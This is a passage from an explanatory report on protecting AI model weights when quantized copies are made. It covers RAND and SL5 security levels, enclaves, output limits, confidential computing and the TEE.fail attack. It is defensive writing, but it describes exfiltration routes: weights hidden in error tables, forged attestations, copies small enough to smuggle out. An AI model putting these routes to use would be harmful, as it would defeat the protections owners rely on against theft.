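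At the lowest threshold, Anthropic recommends showing that stolen weights would not make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Karnofsky's view of the threat. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which, taken literally, would include a hardware limit on all output. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protecting against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Those insiders would include the engineer who quantizes the model.

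### Quantized copies in the rules

Rules about weights often leave open whether they apply to quantized copies. RAND's advice on output limits clearly treats a 4-bit copy as something to protect, but its rule on approving copies refers to copying "the full weights". Although a quantized copy contains every weight in some form, an engineer could easily regard it as a new file that the rule doesn't cover. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, but if a company didn't count quantization as copying, many more people could make complete quantized models.

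Anthropic's table of thresholds and protections refers to "theft of model weights" and, at the higher thresholds, to "stolen or modified model weights". It doesn't mention quantized copies by name. "Modified" is broad enough to include them, though it seems meant mainly to cover models retrained to remove their safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had only the more basic ASL-2. A 4-bit copy of a large model usually loses little capability, so it belongs at the same level as the original. Before storing a 2-bit copy less securely, an owner would have to test it for dangerous capabilities and consider what a thief could restore by retraining it.

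The wording matters beyond one company because, according to GovAI, policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as a scaling policy, so a clear definition would have to appear in both.

A workable definition of weights could include any file that someone could use to rebuild a model with most of the original's dangerous capabilities. It would cover a 4-bit copy, a version without its least useful experts, and a one-bit file that needs retraining before it works. It would not cover a small adapter like the one for Senku-70B, because an adapter is useless without the model it modifies.

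The definition would also change how a company looks for unapproved copies. At level 2, RAND asks owners either to prevent such copies or to search their networks for them regularly. A search for files with the same size or checksum as the original would miss every quantized version, because rounding changes both. The company would need a register of each quantized copy's origin, size and location. It would also have to delete the copies it doesn't use. An engineer who compares GPTQ and AWQ at 3 and 4 bits creates four complete models, and the company may use only one.

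## Quantizing inside a sealed environment under the SL5 Standard

Because a quantization job needs no outside connection, a model's owner could make, test and use the quantized copy inside one guarded environment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes an environment that would allow this. The standard is a first draft and covers only requirements that companies would have to plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips.

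SL5 means security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. The draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices fall short of level 5, and companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

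### Weight enclaves

An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are groups of machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Its chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on the protected models take place in enclaves. Experiments that the models design run elsewhere in the network, on machines that can't read the weights.

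The public can't reach any part of an SL5 network, so a company couldn't serve ordinary customers from one. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the most valuable use of models kept on such a network will increasingly be the company's own automated research. A quantized copy inside an enclave would make that research cheaper to run.

A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Under the draft, companies must set the cap according to the model's size and the threats they face, but the number is left as an open question. As with RAND's limits, the model's effective size is a safer basis for the cap than the size of the 16-bit file.

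The draft protects "covered models", frontier models that pass capability thresholds chosen by the company. It doesn't mention quantized or other derived copies. A 4-bit copy that still passes the threshold would seem to be covered, because the definition depends on what a model can do. A 2-bit copy that scored slightly below it might not be, and the draft lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. It also suggests that less capable models outside could carry out research plans made by a covered model. A heavily quantized copy would be convenient for this, but it should count as covered until someone has tested how much of its lost ability retraining could restore.

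### A quantization job from request to report

The draft SL5 Standard contains no procedure for quantizing a model. The steps below apply its rules to a GPTQ job and do not describe any company's known practice. The example model has a trillion weights in 60 layers. Each layer has 384 experts, and each expert has three weight matrices.

1. An engineer asks to make one 4-bit copy of a particular original with a particular program. Two people approve the request. The draft lets companies decide which actions need two approvals, but for operations on weights, one of the two must be a custodian with the highest clearance.
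2. The engineer develops the program outside the enclave. Reviewers test and sign it, and the enclave's chips check the signature before running it.
3. The calibration text waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it for malicious content, and people review anything the software flags. The text used in the original GPTQ experiments comes to roughly 200,000 words, which one person could read in about 13 hours. The model could also write its own calibration text inside the enclave, so no text would have to come in.
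4. The job reads the original one block at a time and writes the copy to encrypted storage in the enclave. It also enters the copy in the company's register, with a checksum, the people who approved the job and a date for deleting the copy.
5. The copy takes its tests inside the enclave, where another program scores the answers. The tests should cover refusals as well as ability, because quantization has sharply weakened refusals in some small models.
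6. Only the scores and a table of rounding errors leave the enclave.

The last two steps follow the draft's advice on saving outbound bandwidth, which includes adding up results inside the enclave and removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave.

People outside the enclave also need assurance that the scores belong to the registered copy. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system for proving properties of large models that uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to which programs ran. A similar proof could link the scores to a checksum in the register.

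### The output budget

The model has 384 × 3 × 60 = 69,120 expert matrices. If the job reports one 4-byte error figure for each, the table takes up about 276 KB. The 4-bit copy is almost 1.9 million times larger.

| Output | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on 20 tests | 20 × 4 bytes | 80 bytes |
| One error figure per expert matrix | 69,120 × 4 bytes | 276 KB |
| One original matrix at 16 bits | 14.7 million × 2 bytes | 29 MB |
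| Full answers to 10,000 test questions | 10,000 × 2,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 80 MB |
| One error figure per column | 377 million × 4 bytes | 1.5 GB |
| The 4-bit copy | 1 trillion × 4.125 bits | 516 GB |

(The figures for a single matrix and for the columns assume matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, which add up to about a trillion.)

With a limit of 10 GB a year, the company could send out about 100 of the 276 KB tables a day. A table of column errors would use almost two months' allowance, so engineers would have to analyze errors in that much detail inside the enclave.

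A dishonest program could put pieces of the weights where the error figures should be. Reviewers might miss this, but the limit would still apply, so sending out the 4-bit copy would take more than 50 years. The company could also shrink the channel by rounding each error figure to one byte. The table would then be 69 KB and still show which matrices had gone wrong.

### Reviewed functions or an isolated room

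An output limit is one of three kinds of interface that RAND suggests for staff at its level 3. Another is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to misuse, and RAND gives examples for inference and fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, one function would run inputs through the model and return the last layer's output. A second would accept gradients for that layer and return gradients for the inputs. Researchers could use both without seeing the weights between the inputs and the last layer.

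Certifying such functions is hard because they can reveal the weights indirectly. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss the user chooses and returns the result. A quantization function could have a similar flaw if it let users supply any calibration text and see the exact errors. The errors depend on the weights, so many runs with carefully chosen text would gradually reveal information about them. A safer function would offer only a few formats and approved texts, and return only rounded errors.

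RAND's third option is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code there and look at any output, but the computers have no outside connections and their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled. Guards stop anyone from bringing storage or other electronic devices into or out of the room. RAND considers this option promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. It would limit access to 50 people. The option relies on the assumption that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper.

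Quantization makes the search at the door more important, because a quantized copy can fit on a memory card, which is much easier to hide than the drive needed for the original. An engineer with a legitimate quantization job would also have a good excuse for making the smaller file.

At level 5, RAND adds limits on approved transfers out of the isolated network. Several people must review each transfer, the total may not exceed 50 GB a month, and each storage device may hold at most about a hundredth of the full weights, or 20 GB for the 2 TB original. Within these limits, someone would need 26 devices and more than ten months to take out the 4-bit copy, or ten devices and four months for a 1.6-bit copy. The monthly allowance is six times RAND's level 4 ceiling for the same model, so much of the protection at level 5 comes from the reviewers.

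A reviewed function is probably better for routine conversions to a known format, since the engineer needs only the scores and errors. The isolated room is better for developing a new method or investigating a strange failure. The SL5 draft is stricter than either option alone. Its enclaves have no outside connection, and engineers can't run arbitrary code in them, so even a program for viewing a matrix would need to be tested and signed first.

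### Approval for each copy

RAND's rule that several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy is better suited to copying a model to a new data center than to quantization experiments. An engineer who tries three methods with four group sizes each makes 12 copies, about 6 TB in all, and the executive would soon approve them without much thought.

A company could instead approve the whole experiment, with at most 12 temporary copies in one enclave and a deadline for deleting them. The program could delete each copy after testing it, so that only one existed at a time. Keeping the best one would require separate approval from the executive.

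An approval rule that applied only to files would not cover the copies that servers make by rounding the weights while loading them. The company would also have to approve the loading program and keep track of the servers that run it.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that even the server's operating system can't read.

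The owner also needs to know that the TEE is genuine. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner checks this signed statement, called an attestation, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. A quantization program in a TEE could read the original weights, make the quantized copy and encrypt it before writing it to disk. An intruder who controlled the server could copy the encrypted file but couldn't use it.

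RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND sets three conditions for using it at level 4. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must exist only inside it, and it must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. Quantization doesn't meet the last condition as written, because its output is a set of weights. The rule would need an exception for encrypted copies, and there would need to be a safe way to pass their keys between TEEs.

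The hardware has improved since then. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or the fast links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

It also slows work only slightly when properly set up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the subject. With protection on, inference was about 1 to 3 percent slower and training 10 to 13 percent slower, though some poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection was secure.

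Quantization can reduce the slowdown from this protection by letting a model run on fewer chips. In tests, a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four chips and about 3 percent on eight, because more chips exchange more encrypted data. A trillion-weight model at 16 bits would not fit in the memory of eight B200s, but a 4-bit copy would fit on four.

Asad and Grunseid's measurements allow a rough estimate for a quantization job, though they did not test one. Data moves between the main processor and a protected GPU at about 10 GB per second, so loading the 2 TB original would take less than four minutes. A delay of about 12 microseconds on every operation the processor sends to the GPU would add more time. GPTQ would have to round 377 million columns in the example model. If each column took ten operations, the delays would add about 12.6 hours to a job of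 perhaps 130 GPU-hours. Software that sends operations in batches could avoid most of this delay.

Some security gaps remain. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's protections depend on a TEE in the main processor, so a flaw there puts the GPU at risk too. They also warn that current systems can't stop an intruder from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. One remedy would be to merge a job's operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole.

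Sharing the hardware adds another gap. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer who rents some of the GPUs in a shared Blackwell system can't yet verify the software that manages the links between those GPUs or the routes that software has set.

### A physical attack for under $1,000

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD processors. They built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, mostly in secondhand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

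The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way. The researchers could recognize repeated values without decrypting them, which let them work out a secret key behind Intel's attestations. With that key, they could forge attestations for a machine that had no protection. They did not break Nvidia's chips, but they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

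A thief with this ability could trick an owner into sending a model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. The size of the copy would then matter little, because the owner would deliver it voluntarily.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. The processors Intel lists include the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their tests.

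Inside an SL5 facility, the attack would be difficult because the intruder would have to tamper with a server in a guarded area where at least two people with the highest clearance must always be present. The draft also requires chips that resist tampering. At a customer's site, however, the customer controls the room. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from machines in verified locations or from individual processors known to be in secure places. Either method helps when the owner trusts the people who run the building.

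### The cost to engineers

When a quantized model performs badly, engineers usually look at the numbers inside it. A table with one error figure per matrix would show them where to look, but often not what went wrong. Engineers who had only scores and weight errors could easily have missed the large activations that corrupted some answers from Meta's FP8 version of Llama 3.1 405B.

Reviewed diagnostic tools could supply more detail while using little bandwidth. A histogram of the values in one matrix, with 256 bars of 4 bytes each, is 1 KB, so histograms of the 100 worst matrices would total about 100 KB. They would show outliers, and similar histograms of the activations might have exposed Meta's problem. For less familiar failures, engineers would still need to examine the values directly, in an isolated room or with viewing tools approved for the enclave.

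Confidential computing makes debugging harder still. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) disable features such as breakpoints, traces and counters, according to a joint paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security company Irregular. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tools switch off their GPU tracing in protected mode, and that the usual GPU timers become unreliable. As a result, software that times several versions of an operation to find the fastest may pick the wrong one.

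Engineers could do most of this work outside the enclave, because an operation's speed depends mainly on the format and shape of its matrices. They could use random weights or an open model with a similar layout, then send the finished code in for review. The SL5 draft supports rapid prototyping on machines without access to protected weights.

Accuracy problems are harder to reproduce outside the enclave because they often depend on the actual weights. RAND's level 4 also requires a delay (24 hours, for example) before anyone can approve a change to the code that interacts with the weights. An engineer who normally tries 20 fixes a day might manage only one. Good diagnostic tools would reduce the number of attempts needed, but developing a new quantization method inside an enclave would still be slow. RAND reports that its experts disagreed most about measures at levels 4 and 5 that would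 seriously reduce productivity or collaboration.

### Copies for cloud partners

A company that sells access through several cloud providers may need a different format for each provider's chips. It could send every provider the original to convert, or make all the versions itself so that the providers never hold the original. Three 4-bit versions of the trillion-weight model would total about 1.5 TB, less than one 16-bit original. The company would need some of each provider's chips in its own facility to test the copies before sending them.

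Delivering the copies would still put them in someone else's building. For level 4, RAND recommends that third parties never have access to the weights, and it suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its storage requirements. A special arrangement with a separate room for the owner's hardware might meet them. If the provider's staff could enter that room, the owner would also need hardware that resists physical attacks.

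### Sealed models at customers

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own hardware so that their data never leaves the building. Irregular describes three parties with secrets to protect: the model's owner, the customer with sensitive data, and the provider that hosts the service and wants to assure the other two that it can't see their secrets. Irregular's joint paper with Anthropic sets out design principles for serving all three with TEEs, but it doesn't show that suppliers already protect models this way at customers' sites. Mistral's chief technology officer has described a less protected arrangement, in which customers have the company's software once they deploy it.

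For the long term, RAND proposes a specialized device that would hold the weights in a tamperproof case. It would resemble the hardware security modules that protect the internet's most important encryption keys. The device would answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for sending out weights. RAND expects that at level 5, all models running on customers' premises would use such devices, but in 2024 it knew of none that existed.

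Such a device couldn't quantize its own model, because RAND would limit it to inference and fine-tuning. The supplier would have to make the quantized copy beforehand in an isolated network and load it onto the device there. Each new format would need another approved job and possibly a delivery of new devices. A smaller copy would need less protected memory in each device, so suppliers would have a strong reason to quantize before sealing.

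Until such devices exist, a supplier can use confidential computing on ordinary servers. This would probably have stopped the customer's employee who leaked Miqu, but it would be much less reliable against a customer willing to open the server and attack the hardware.
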